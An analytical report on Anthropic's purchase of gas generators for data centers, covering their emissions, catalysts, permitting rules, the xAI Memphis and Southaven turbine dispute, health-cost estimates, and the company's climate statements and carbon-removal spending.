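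The engines could easily last for decades with proper maintenance. Caterpillar's example schedule, which Holbrook and colleagues cite, puts a major overhaul at 80,000 running hours. At about 7,000 hours a year, the overhaul would come after about 11 years, and its cost might make that a good time to retire some of the engines.

There is some evidence that Anthropic expects to use the generators long term. In September, before the Financial Times reported the purchase, Holbrook and colleagues wrote that the company's main Texas campus would have more than 1.5 GW of off-grid generation. That is close to the size of the OnePWR order, though they did not link the campus to the order. This is only weak evidence that the generators would run for decades, because an off-grid site can get a grid connection later.

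A flexible grid connection could make the bridge period much shorter. Power lines and plants are often short of capacity for only a few hours a year, and a data center that agrees to draw less in those hours may connect years earlier, according to Princeton research described in Energy Connects' *Flexible Power Accelerates Data-Center Projects, Princeton Says*. Anthropic's generators could cover those hours while the grid supplied the rest. Batteries could also cover some of them, an option that Georgetown and Duke researchers examined in a report described in Canary Media's *Why batteries, not gas plants, should be data centers' first choice*.

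Anthropic might have to pay more to switch to grid power, however. Newkirk and colleagues put the price of grid power in Houston at $55 per megawatt-hour. Fuel for the generators would cost about $36 with gas at $4 per million Btu, and maintenance might add $10. On those figures, the company would save money if it kept running its own generators, unless gas rose above about $5.

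## Air pollution near the generators

With modern catalysts, the generators would emit about 1,150 tonnes of nitrogen oxides (NOx) a year at 80% of capacity. Without catalysts, they would emit roughly 8,000 to 16,500 tonnes, which would make them one of the most polluting gas plants in the United States if they were all at one site. US permit rules make catalysts likely at any large site, but only if companies get permits before running their machines. xAI ran dozens of gas turbines without permits near Memphis, where Anthropic rents computing capacity.

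### What comes out of the exhaust

Air is mostly nitrogen, which normally doesn't react with oxygen. In the hottest parts of a flame, above roughly 1,500°C, some of it does, forming nitrogen oxides (NOx). Large gas engines limit this by mixing in about twice as much air as the fuel needs, which cools the flame. But with too much air, the engine misfires and more fuel escapes partly burned.

Nitrogen dioxide, one form of NOx, inflames the airways and can trigger asthma attacks. NOx also reacts with organic compounds in sunlight to form ozone, another lung irritant, and with ammonia to form fine particles. These reactions take hours, so much of the harm can occur far downwind.

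Carbon monoxide forms when carbon in the fuel has too little time or heat to burn completely. It reduces the blood's capacity to carry oxygen, but outdoors it usually disperses before reaching dangerous levels. Formaldehyde forms when methane burns only partially. This happens to some of the gas trapped in an engine's crevices, because it comes out when the cylinder is already cooling. Formaldehyde causes cancer and irritates the eyes and throat, and like the other organic compounds in the exhaust, it helps form ozone.

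PM2.5, particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres, reach deep into the lungs and contribute to heart disease, strokes and lung cancer. Gas produces little soot, so the particles in a gas engine's exhaust come mainly from lubricating oil that gets past the piston rings and from organic vapors that condense as the exhaust cools. The fleet would emit around 470 tonnes of particles a year at 80% of capacity, based on the Environmental Protection Agency's general factor for this type of engine of about 0.01 pounds per million Btu. More particles would form later from the fleet's NOx.

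### What catalysts remove

Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) is the main control for NOx. A pump sprays urea or ammonia into the exhaust, and the ammonia reacts with NOx on a catalyst to form nitrogen and water. A good system removes about 90% of the NOx. A little ammonia passes through unused and can form particles in the outside air, so the operator has to avoid spraying too much.

An oxidation catalyst, usually coated with platinum or palladium, burns off most of the carbon monoxide and formaldehyde, though little of the methane.

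Both catalysts work only when hot. The Caterpillar sets for the Monarch campus in West Virginia can go from zero to full load in about seven seconds, according to Heavy Equipment Guide, but a cold catalyst may need several minutes to warm up. If each of Anthropic's engines started 200 times a year and ran for 15 minutes before its SCR took effect, the engines would emit about 60 extra tonnes of NOx a year. Breakdowns would add more than cold starts. If the SCR systems were broken for 5% of running hours and the engines kept running, annual NOx emissions would rise by almost a third.

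### Estimating the NOx

Manufacturers state NOx emissions in grams per horsepower-hour of work at the engine's shaft. One horsepower is 0.746 kilowatts, and a generator turns about 97% of the shaft's energy into electricity. At full power all year, the fleet would therefore need:

14.9 billion kWh ÷ 0.746 ÷ 0.97 = 20.6 billion horsepower-hours

The permit application for the Monarch campus gives nearly the same ratio. It lists 864 main engines, each producing 3,513 horsepower and 2.5 MW of electricity (Ross, 2026, *3 buildings, nearly 1,000 natural gas, diesel engines*). Scaling to 1.7 GW gives 680 engines and 20.9 billion horsepower-hours.

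Caterpillar offers the G3520H at settings of 0.5 and 1.0 gram of NOx per horsepower-hour. With selective catalytic reduction (SCR), 0.07 grams is a realistic target. The table shows each rate multiplied by the fleet's output.

| NOx, grams per horsepower-hour | Controls | Tonnes a year at full power | Tonnes a year at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | SCR working well | 1,400 | 1,150 |
| 0.5 | Low-NOx setting, no SCR | 10,300 | 8,200 |
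| 1.0 | Standard setting, no SCR | 20,600 | 16,500 |

SCR therefore matters far more than the choice of engine or its running hours. The Monarch engines will have it, and Anthropic's probably would too, though neither Anthropic nor OnePWR has said so. If the fleet ran as backup for 100 hours a year, it would emit about 120 tonnes at the 0.5-gram setting.

Formaldehyde could be a bigger problem than would be expected from the NOx figures. The EPA's general emission factor for these engines is 0.053 pounds per million Btu. At that rate, the generators would emit about 2,500 tonnes a year running at 80% of capacity without a catalyst, or 250 tonnes with an oxidation catalyst that removed 90%. The factor is probably too high for new engines, as is the agency's methane factor, but even a third of that amount would be a lot of carcinogenic gas to release near homes.

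### Permits and federal limits

Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA sets emission limits for new engines and standards for outdoor air quality. States issue most of the permits under plans that the EPA approves.

The federal limits per horsepower-hour for a large new gas engine in regular use are 1.0 gram of NOx, 2.0 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.7 grams of other organic compounds. Caterpillar's engines can meet the NOx limit without SCR. If this were the only rule, Anthropic could legally emit more than 20,000 tonnes of NOx a year.

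The stricter requirements come from New Source Review, the permit process for building a large source of pollution. Where the air meets national standards, an engine plant counts as a major source if it could emit 250 short tons of a pollutant such as NOx a year. (A short ton is 0.907 tonnes.) Some types of plant have a threshold of 100 short tons, which is also the usual threshold for a separate federal operating permit. In areas with poor air, the New Source Review threshold can fall to 50, 25 or 10 short tons.

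Regulators count what a plant could emit running all year, unless the permit limits its hours. The operator of a major source must use the best available control technology, model the plant's effect on the surrounding air and go through public comment. In areas that already violate the ozone standard, the operator must also pay for cuts in pollution elsewhere.

A site would cross the 250-ton threshold with the following amounts of engine capacity:

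- About 19 MW at 1.0 gram per horsepower-hour
- About 37 MW at 0.5 grams
- About 270 MW at 0.07 grams

Without SCR, Anthropic could hardly build a useful power plant for a data center and stay below the threshold. With SCR, it could do so by spreading the generators over seven or more separate sites. A single 1.7 GW site would be a major source even with SCR, unless Anthropic accepted a limit of about 1,400 full-power hours a year. Texas, the state most often suggested for the generators, also requires the best available controls at smaller sources, so a minor permit there wouldn't exempt the engines.

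A separate rule covers hazardous pollutants such as formaldehyde. A site is a major source of these pollutants if it could emit 10 short tons a year of any one of them, or 25 tons of several combined. Two uncontrolled 2.5 MW engines would reach the 10-ton threshold for formaldehyde, based on the EPA's emission factor. New engines at major sources must cut carbon monoxide by 93% or keep formaldehyde below a set concentration. In practice, operators nearly always need an oxidation catalyst to do either.

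### How West Virginia applies the rules

A power plant regulated as a minor source can still emit substantial pollution. Under its rule for minor sources, West Virginia's environmental department proposed to allow another data center power campus to emit 194 short tons of NOx, 206 of carbon monoxide and 187 of PM2.5 a year (West Virginia DEP, 2025). The nearly equal NOx and PM2.5 figures show that particles can remain a large part of the problem at a plant with low NOx emissions.

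In another case, residents objected to pollution from a plant proposed by the developer Fundamental Data. The department said it lacked the regulatory power to address their concerns, according to Government Technology. It classed the plant as minor because the company had not reported potential emissions above 100 tons of any regulated pollutant. That classification depends on the developer's own figures, so outsiders have good reason to check them. Oil & Gas Watch's *Wave of gas plants for data centers threatens communities* describes a proposed data center plant whose permit documents allow nearly 29,000 pounds (about 14.5 tons) of hazardous pollutants a year, well under the combined threshold of 25 tons.

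The Monarch application could eventually be the best comparison for Anthropic's purchase, since it covers Caterpillar engines on a similar scale. At 0.07 grams and full power, its main engines would emit about 2,050 short tons of NOx a year. Morgan King of the West Virginia Citizen Action Group told Ross that the campus would be a major source. Once the state finds the application complete, it has 90 days to decide on a draft permit, and the public has 30 days to comment on the draft. The developer filed in April, and Monarch was still on West Virginia DEP's *NSR Permit Applications* list in a version that included comment deadlines as late as 30 November.

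### What changed in 2026

The EPA made or proposed several changes in 2026 to speed up data center projects. Jones (2026), in *Data Center Permits Face EPA Oversight Shift*, lists the main ones as of mid-October:

- In May, the EPA proposed letting developers build parts of a plant that emit nothing, such as wiring, pipes and concrete pads, before they have a major-source permit.
- Also in May, it confirmed that certain emergency engines may run for up to 50 hours a year outside emergencies to support the grid.
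- In July, it proposed ending the federal requirement that states notify the public and take comments before issuing minor-source permits.
- Also in July, it issued guidance that the Acid Rain Program does not cover off-grid plants that supply data centers.

None of these raises the limit on what an engine may emit. The proposal on public notice would probably matter most to people near a plant of a few hundred megawatts, because they might learn about the plant only after the state had approved it. States could keep their own notice rules. The EPA says the change would empower states, while environmentalists say it would silence communities (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA proposal could sideline the public on data center permits*).

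The proposal on early construction may also make it harder for state officials to refuse a permit, because a company that has already poured the foundations has more to lose.

The Acid Rain guidance that the EPA (2026) announced on 27 July concerns a program that requires power plants to measure their emissions continuously and report them publicly. Those reports would provide useful information about an off-grid data center. But the program generally exempts new gas-burning units of 25 MW or less, and large piston engines are far smaller than that, so the guidance matters less for this purchase than it would if Anthropic had bought big turbines.

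In September, Harder (2026) wrote in *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* that the administration's moves could intensify both parties' already fierce opposition to data centers.

### The Memphis turbines

The best-documented case of on-site gas power for AI is xAI's complex on the border of Tennessee and Mississippi. xAI, now part of SpaceX, started building its first data center there, Colossus 1, in spring 2024, next to historically Black neighborhoods in South Memphis. Floodlight's *A different set of rules* reports that in April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center released thermal images showing that xAI had been running more than 30 turbines at the site without permits. County officials maintained that the turbines didn't need permits, although the EPA had long held that such turbines do. In July 2025 the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines.

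A month later, *We Are the Last of the Forgotten*, a Time investigation (Chow, 2025), reported data linking the data center to surges in nearby pollution. South Memphis has other industrial sources of pollution, so such data cannot easily isolate the turbines' share.

xAI put the power plant for its second data center, Colossus 2, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company in July 2025 that the turbines would not need permits. The regulator considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. xAI began installing them in August. In January 2026 the EPA stated that temporary turbines above the emissions thresholds need permits. Drone footage showed turbines still running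 in Southaven almost two weeks later.

State regulators unanimously approved a separate permit for 41 permanent turbines in March, after hundreds of residents gathered to oppose it, according to Mississippi Free Press' *xAI Gas Turbines Causing Harm in Southaven*. The state permit board upheld the approval after a hearing on 9 and 10 November, according to Ireland (2026) in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*. The permit makes the permanent plant legal under state rules but does not settle whether xAI broke the law by running the temporary turbines.

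Residents also complain about noise. Some have filed a class action saying that the almost constant sound of the turbines disrupts their sleep and lowers the value of their homes, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). Several hundred piston engines could cause similar complaints. At Monarch, the developer has promised earth banks, trees and equipment inside the buildings to reduce noise.

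### The NAACP lawsuit

The civil rights group NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April 2026 over 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW. The power plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP. The plaintiffs want the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, order the best available pollution controls and impose penalties. In May they asked the court to stop the turbines while the case continues, arguing that the community was already burdened by air pollution (Earthjustice, 2026).

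xAI's defense is partly that it relied on what the state told it. It also argued that the NAACP could not sue on its members' behalf, and that the Constitution lets only the executive branch enforce federal law, according to Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side in June. It said that restricting the turbines could harm national security because the US military uses xAI's systems.

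On 19 October the court rejected the department's attempt to end the case, and on 30 October Judge Debra Brown denied xAI's motion to dismiss it. She found that the state had given xAI fair notice of its position, but that the court did not have to follow that position. She also found that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved plan, and that citizens' suits under the Clean Air Act were constitutional. The ruling allows the case to proceed but does not decide whether xAI violated the law (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026).

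The ruling makes it riskier for a company to rely on a friendly state regulator, but the possible fines are fairly small for companies this large. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million a year. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, a year of fines would total $1.2 billion. Climate Power says Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for its Memphis capacity, so even that penalty would be less than a month of those payments. An order to shut down the turbines or fit catalysts would probably have more effect than a fine, although SpaceX said in July that it would need a year to remove all the unpermitted turbines, according to *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas turbines* (Campbell, 2026).

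### Who breathes the exhaust

In July, Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) revealed that xAI had installed 59 turbines for Colossus 2 without federal permits, about twice the number it had acknowledged. Reuters used a public records request to obtain emails between the state and xAI's consultants, which included manufacturers' emissions data for 32 of the turbines, 30 of them in Southaven. It then estimated what those 30 would emit if they ran all year at 80% of capacity.

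Pakistan Today's *xAI turbines near Black communities face permit scrutiny* (2026) gives those estimates and describes the analysis in detail. The table compares them, in short tons a year, with the potential emissions the NAACP alleges and with the higher alleged figures in Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

| Source | Turbines | NOx | Carbon monoxide | Formaldehyde |
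|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAACP lawsuit | 27 | 1,700 | 500 | 19 |
| Reuters | 30 | 2,500 | 4,000 | 22 |
| Tom's Hardware | Not stated | Over 5,000 | Not stated | 47 |

Applying Reuters' rates to all 59 turbines would give about 4,900 tons of NOx and 43 tons of formaldehyde, close to the highest figures. The eightfold gap in carbon monoxide is harder to explain, though some turbine models emit much more of it than others. All of these figures are calculations of what the turbines could emit, not measurements of actual emissions.

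Nicholas Mailloux, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Reuters that 2,500 tons of NOx would make the site comparable to the 25 highest-emitting gas plants in the country. Nearby residents are largely Black, and government data show that their communities already have unusually high rates of lung disease, so the pollution is likely to do more harm there than it would in a healthier population.

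Reuters also cited a 2022 study of power plant locations in American cities by researchers at UCLA and Columbia University, including Lara Cushing (UCLA, *Pollution from unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities*, 2026). The study found that fossil fuel plants were more likely to be in or near neighborhoods that government-backed maps of the 1930s had marked as risky for lenders, many of them Black. Land there is often cheap and already industrial, so a company can repeat the pattern simply by looking for a convenient site. Anthropic could do the same with its generators unless it checks who lives downwind.

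Anthropic is a customer at the Memphis data centers and not a defendant in the lawsuit. Climate Power's release doesn't specify which of the data centers Anthropic uses, so it is unclear how much of its computing depends on the Southaven turbines. But a customer this large could probably insist on pollution controls. With its own generators, Anthropic will control the exhaust more directly and be less able to blame another company for it.

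### Where turbines are a poor guide to engines

Memphis is an example of how permits can fail, but its emissions figures don't transfer directly to piston engines. The NAACP's figure for NOx works out to about 0.36 kg per megawatt-hour. A Caterpillar engine at the 0.5-gram setting would emit about 0.7 kg without SCR, or 0.1 kg with it. With SCR, Anthropic's whole fleet would have the potential to emit about 1,600 short tons a year, slightly less than the lawsuit alleges for turbines with less than a third of the fleet's capacity. Without SCR, it could emit more than 11,000 short tons.

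Engines emit much more formaldehyde than turbines. Scaled up to 1.7 GW running at 80% of capacity, the lawsuit's figure for turbines comes to about 47 tonnes a year, compared with perhaps 250 tonnes from engines with a good oxidation catalyst. PM2.5 emissions are about the same for both. The lawsuit's 180 tons for turbines would scale up to about 450 tonnes, close to the 470 estimated for engines.

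The legal dispute over mobile turbines may also turn out differently for engines. Federal rules exempt some portable piston engines from permits for stationary sources if they stay at a site for less than 12 months, and replacing one engine with another doesn't restart the 12 months. This exemption should not cover generators that Anthropic uses as a data center's long-term power supply. A developer could still try to use it for the first few months, while the developer is waiting for a permit and computing time is most valuable.

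### Health costs

Researchers usually estimate the health costs of power plants in four steps. They add up the emissions, use a model of wind and chemistry to calculate how much PM2.5 and ozone reaches each county, apply death and illness rates from studies of exposed populations, and convert the result into dollars.

In *The Unpaid Toll* (2024), Han and colleagues applied this approach to American data centers and found that their health costs could exceed $20 billion a year by about 2030. The projection that Climate Power cited in July was lower, at most $9.2 billion a year. At both ends of that projection's range, the cost is about $15 million per death, so nearly all of the total comes from the value the researchers placed on avoiding a death. Asthma attacks and missed school days may affect many more people but add little to the total.

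Dividing a national total by capacity would give a number for Anthropic's generators, but it would be close to meaningless. For small changes in PM2.5, the calculation is roughly:

Extra deaths a year = people exposed × normal death rate × added risk per microgram × added micrograms per cubic metre

Suppose 500,000 adults live downwind, 1% of them die in a normal year, each added microgram raises the death rate by 0.6%, and the plant adds a tenth of a microgram. The formula then gives three extra deaths a year. For the same plant near a town of 5,000 adults, it would give 0.03 a year, or one death in about 33 years. These numbers are illustrative, but sites suitable for a large data center can easily differ this much in nearby population.

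The wind determines how often the exhaust blows toward homes, and taller stacks dilute it more before it reaches the ground. The effect of the NOx also depends on the pollution already in the air. NOx forms more particles where farms release a lot of ammonia, especially in cold weather. In some city centers, adding NOx can reduce ozone nearby while increasing it farther downwind. An asthma estimate would also need the number of local children and their current asthma rate.

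The fleet's NOx emissions could also vary by a factor of 14, depending on how the engines are set and whether they have SCR. Because of this range and the unknown site, any specific number of deaths or asthma attacks would be a guess. A major-source permit application would provide much of the missing information, because the applicant has to give the location, stack heights and emission rates and model the pollution at ground level. A minor-source permit might include much less.

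## Whether the purchase fits Anthropic's climate statements

The purchase breaks no climate promise, because Anthropic has never publicly promised to limit its emissions or avoid gas. It fits poorly with the company's October 2026 statement that it is working to add geothermal, wind and solar power, since its only known renewable power commitments are outside the United States. Anthropic also helps pay for carbon removal, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it, but at recent prices the whole fund it joined would pay to remove less than five months of the generators' emissions. Owning the generators should make their emissions easier to see, because those emissions would normally count as Anthropic's own in the reports that California requires.

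### No target to miss

In August 2026, Raimonde and Maxwell reported in *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* that Anthropic had not disclosed its greenhouse gas emissions, published a sustainability report or pledged to reach net zero, which means removing as much greenhouse gas as it emits. Anthropic does not appear to have published an emissions target since.

This is unusual for a company of Anthropic's size. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026), a report for the business research group The Conference Board, found that 84% of the companies in the S&P 500 had a public climate target in 2025, but only 34% of those in the Russell 3000, which includes many smaller firms. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft all have net-zero goals and report their emissions.

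A target would not necessarily have stopped the purchase. Emissions at those four companies are rising quickly as they build data centers, and Jones warned that many corporate targets are at risk. But outsiders can measure a company against its target. Without one, critics can argue that Anthropic should do more, but not that it has broken a commitment.

Anthropic has a reasonable excuse for not promising to cut emissions by some percentage from a past year's level, because its electricity use is growing severalfold. It could still have set a limit on emissions per megawatt-hour, or promised to match a rising share of its demand with new clean power.

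### Statements about AI and the environment

Buying gas generators is consistent with Anthropic's July 2025 policy report, which called for faster gas permits.

In the same month, Anthropic announced a $2 million gift to Carnegie Mellon University, half for energy research, including the use of AI to manage power grids, and half for cybersecurity education. Anthropic wrote that AI would be "a powerful tool to support emissions reductions". It planned to keep investing in this area and was looking for partners who study how to reduce environmental harm.

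That statement doesn't limit how Anthropic powers its data centers. The generators cost 3,400 times as much as the energy research gift, but that ratio is a poor measure of their relative effects. Cutting the American power industry's emissions by 0.4% would offset the whole fleet's emissions. Better grid management could conceivably achieve that, but it would be hard to credit much of the cut to a $1 million grant.

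In its February 2026 pledge on electricity prices, Anthropic also promised to be a responsible neighbor, which it said "means addressing environmental impacts, including deploying water-efficient cooling technologies". This promise is in a paragraph on local communities, so it probably refers to water, noise and air pollution more than to climate change.

The February commitments would probably apply directly to the generators' sites, but not to the rented capacity in Memphis. A spokesperson told Raimonde and Maxwell that Anthropic was talking to residents and officials in Memphis, including the mayor.

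Water use is the only specific example in the sentence, and piston engines do fairly well on it. They usually have sealed radiators and use much less water than a steam plant with cooling towers. Air pollution is a harder test because it depends mostly on whether the engines have catalysts. Anthropic set no limit on it in February, but it could hardly claim to be addressing environmental impacts if it ran the engines without catalysts, even where a permit allowed that.

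### A broader energy mix

On its October infrastructure page, Anthropic wrote that it was "working to broaden our energy mix with geothermal, wind, solar, and emerging technologies", as quoted by Better Data Center Project. The statement gives no amount, date or location, so one small wind contract would make it true. Anthropic had already agreed to buy the generators by then, and it defended gas on the same page, so it was not presenting itself as a company that avoids fossil fuels.

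The statement can be compared with the renewable power Anthropic has signed up for, all of it in Norway and Canada as of November. Better Data Center Project traces the Norwegian commitment to a data center lease with the company Bitdeer. It traces the Canadian one to the developer EverWind's $10 billion plan, announced on 16 October, for a data center campus and renewable power in Nova Scotia.

The Canadian plan is more useful than the Norwegian one if it leads to new wind farms. Norway already gets nearly all its electricity from hydropower, so a data center there can run on clean power without anyone building more of it. Norway also exports electricity to countries that still burn gas, and a large new customer may leave less for export. Neither commitment would reduce emissions from a gas-powered site in Texas.

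Anthropic's American sites would use about 67 TWh in 2028 in the middle case of Better Data Center Project's estimate. Getting a tenth of that from new plants would take about 2.7 GW of solar panels in a sunny place, or 1.9 GW of wind turbines running at 40% of capacity. Matching the generators' output of 11.9 TWh would take about 4.9 GW of solar panels. Big technology companies have signed contracts this large.

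Anthropic's need for speed does not explain why it has no such contract in the United States. A company can support a new wind farm through a virtual power purchase agreement, which doesn't require connecting the wind farm to the data center. The buyer and the developer agree on a price, say $40 per megawatt-hour, and the wind farm sells its electricity to the local grid. If the market price is $30, the buyer pays the developer the $10 difference, and if it is $50, the developer pays the buyer $10. The guaranteed income helps the developer borrow the money to build.

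Anthropic could have signed agreements like this while also buying generators, without delaying any data centers. The agreements would have carried some financial risk, since market prices could stay below the agreed price for years, but would have required very little money upfront.

Anthropic's hiring suggests that it is preparing to buy clean power. OraCore's *Anthropic buys carbon removal, skips clean power*, a summary of June reporting by the climate news site Heatmap, lists three people Anthropic hired in March and April. One had worked on clean energy strategy for Google's data centers, another had bought energy for Meta's, and the third came from the Massachusetts Clean Energy Center and the US Department of Energy. Anthropic also advertised an energy accounting job that involved power purchase agreements and renewable energy certificates.

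Large power contracts often take a year or more to negotiate, so the lack of an American deal by November is only weak evidence that none is coming. If there is still no deal by the end of 2027, the October statement will be much less credible. Anthropic also has more to improve than most of its competitors. According to OraCore, Cleanview data showed that, among the companies compared, only xAI had data centers with a higher carbon intensity.

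### Frontier and carbon removal

Anthropic's clearest climate commitment is its membership in Frontier, a group of companies that jointly buy carbon removal. Heatmap called Anthropic's entry particularly notable because neither it nor OpenAI had made any public climate commitment before.

Frontier belongs to the payments company Stripe, and a team of technical and commercial specialists runs it for the buyers, according to Frontier's *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal*. An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that hardly exists yet. Donors first used one to speed up a pneumococcal vaccine for poorer countries. Frontier's specialists choose promising carbon removal companies, and the buyers agree to pay a set price for each tonne delivered. The companies can use these contracts to raise money for a plant. Frontier also pays some younger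 companies in advance.

Frontier began in 2022 with a plan to spend $1 billion by 2030. On 17 June 2026 it added $915 million, bringing the total to $1.8 billion, according to its announcement *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026). The participating buyers include Stripe, Google, Shopify, Salesforce, H&M Group and Anthropic. Frontier plans to concentrate the new money on about 10 to 15 projects, mostly under contracts of eight to ten years.

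Frontier did not publish each buyer's share. If the six named companies paid equally, Anthropic's share would be about $150 million, or 4.5% of the generators' price. Its actual share could easily be several times larger or smaller.

The cost of removing the fleet's emissions depends mostly on the price per tonne. ChatAI's *Anthropic Enters Carbon Removal Market Through Frontier’s New $915 Million Commitment* reports that Frontier has so far signed contracts worth nearly $700 million for 1.8 million tonnes, or about $390 a tonne. Frontier expects prices between $60 and $300 a tonne once the main methods operate at very large scale. The table uses Joshi's estimate of 6 million tonnes a year and spreads the cost over 11.9 TWh of electricity.

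| Price per tonne removed | Cost per year | Added cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.6 billion | $50 |
| $390 | $2.3 billion | $197 |
| $500 | $3.0 billion | $252 |

If carbon removal cost $500 a tonne, Anthropic would spend almost as much on it every year as it spent on the generators. At $100 a tonne, a year of removal would cost about half of what Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX each month for computing. That would still nearly double the cost of the generators' electricity, which is about $65 per megawatt-hour before maintenance.

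Anthropic couldn't currently buy that much removal at any price. Frontier's suppliers delivered about 23,000 tonnes in 2025 and expect to remove more than 50,000 in 2026. The generators would emit 50,000 tonnes in about three days. More than 350 companies have started buying carbon removal since 2022. Together they have bought nearly four million tonnes, most of it not yet delivered, which would cover eight months of the generators' emissions.

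The physical requirements are also large. Frontier assumes that machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air need about 2 MWh of electricity per tonne. Removing 6 million tonnes would take 12 TWh of clean electricity, about as much as the generators would produce. Anthropic would do better to run the data center on that electricity directly, unless it were available only elsewhere or at the wrong time of day. Another method is to spread crushed rock on farmland, where it reacts with carbon dioxide. At Frontier's ratios, removing the same 6 million tonnes this way would take about 24 million tonnes of rock a year, spread over an area the size of Vermont.

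Cutting emissions would usually be cheaper than paying to remove them. Replacing the generators with a mostly solar supply in west Texas would cost roughly $140 per tonne avoided, and adding some solar panels to a gas-powered site could cost almost nothing per tonne. Hannah Bebbington Valori, who runs Frontier, thinks companies that buy carbon removal should still reduce their own emissions. "We should hold folks' feet to the fire on this," she said, according to OraCore.

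Frontier's main purpose is to make carbon removal cheaper, so the tonnes it buys are an incomplete measure of its value. If an extra $100 million lowered the eventual price of removal by $1 a tonne, and the world later removed a billion tonnes a year, the saving would be $1 billion a year. Heatmap suggested that Anthropic's decision to join Frontier might be a sign that companies are moving away from a narrow focus on carbon accounting. OraCore cites a similar argument from Jane Flegal of the Searchlight Institute, who wants companies to put money wherever it helps the climate most, whether that is a geothermal plant, a power line or a better transformer.

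This is a good argument for joining Frontier, but it also counts against the generator purchase. If Anthropic gets credit for helping create a market for carbon removal, it should also take some blame for encouraging manufacturers to build more gas engines. Its effect on gas engine production could be larger, since the generator order is nearly four times the size of the whole $915 million fund.

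Anthropic does not appear to have claimed that its Frontier funding cancels out its emissions from gas. Joining Frontier was a contribution to climate technology, and it would have been just as worthwhile if Anthropic had never bought a generator.

### The carbon capture plan

The companies that made and sold Anthropic's generators planned to capture carbon dioxide from gas plants as part of a joint project with Vero3, which Caterpillar (2026) announced in March.

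Caterpillar would lead the early engineering of the capture system, and OnePWR would run the power plants. Vero3 would own and run the capture and storage equipment and turn the resulting tax credits into cash. The partners expected to launch their first project, a 500 MW site, in 2026, but they did not announce a customer, a cost or the share of carbon dioxide they would capture.

A 500 MW plant of G3520H engines running at 80% of capacity would emit about 1.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Capturing 90% of that would cut the emissions of a 1.7 GW fleet by a little over a quarter.

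The usual method of capturing carbon dioxide cools the exhaust and blows it upward through a tower while a liquid containing amines, which bind carbon dioxide, trickles down. Pumps move the liquid to a second tower, where heat releases the carbon dioxide. Compressors then squeeze the gas for transport and storage, and the liquid returns to the first tower.

Carbon dioxide is hard to capture from engine exhaust. The extra air that keeps the flame cool dilutes it to around 5% of the exhaust, compared with roughly 13% at a coal plant. To collect one tonne, the operator has to process about 11,000 cubic metres of engine exhaust, against about 4,000 from coal. The larger volume requires larger towers and more powerful fans. The exhaust also contains a lot of leftover oxygen, which slowly breaks down the amines. A 1.7 GW fleet could have nearly 700 engines, each with its own exhaust pipe, so the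 operator would need a lot of ductwork to combine the exhaust.

Engines have one advantage over coal plants for carbon capture. Their hot exhaust could supply most of the heat the process needs, while a coal plant has to divert steam from its turbines. Driving a tonne of carbon dioxide out of the liquid takes roughly 3.5 gigajoules (GJ), so capturing 90% of an engine's emissions takes about 1.5 GJ per megawatt-hour of electricity. The exhaust carries perhaps 1.7 GJ of usable heat per megawatt-hour.

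The federal tax credit for storing carbon dioxide is worth up to $85 a tonne. If Anthropic captured 90% of 5.5 million tonnes a year, the credits could bring in about $420 million. Estimates for gas plants often put the cost of capture at $100 a tonne or more, and capture from engines could well cost more. At $120 a tonne, Anthropic would pay about $170 million a year after the credit, or $15 per megawatt-hour. Removing the same carbon dioxide from the air would cost many times more at today's prices, so capture would be the better option at a site with suitable storage rock nearby.

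This plan is only weakly connected to Anthropic's purchase. OnePWR was part of both, and its 500 MW site might have used some of the generators Anthropic later bought. But OnePWR had ordered the machines long before the March announcement, and nothing public suggests that the sale included capture equipment or an agreement with Vero3.

The sale may have ended the plan to capture carbon dioxide, since capture would have made projects more expensive for a company already short of money. Anthropic has not said that it will capture any, so the March announcement shouldn't count in Anthropic's favor. It could still design sites with room for capture equipment, which would be much cheaper than rearranging them later.

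### How ownership changes the accounting

Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, companies divide their emissions into three groups. Scope 1 covers sources that a company owns or controls. Scope 2 covers the production of energy it buys, mainly electricity. Scope 3 covers the rest of its supply chain and the use of its products.

If Anthropic had bought power from OnePWR, as it first planned, the generators' emissions would have counted as Scope 1 for OnePWR and Scope 2 for Anthropic. Buying the generators would normally make them Scope 1 emissions for Anthropic instead. The table shows how the arrangement affects what Anthropic reports.

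| Arrangement | Anthropic's class for the exhaust | Can renewable certificates lower the reported figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic owns and runs the generators | Scope 1 | No |
| OnePWR owns them and sells Anthropic the power | Scope 2 | Usually |
| A landlord owns them and rents out the data center | Scope 2 or 3 | Often |

Methane that leaks from wells and pipelines is Scope 3 in all three cases.

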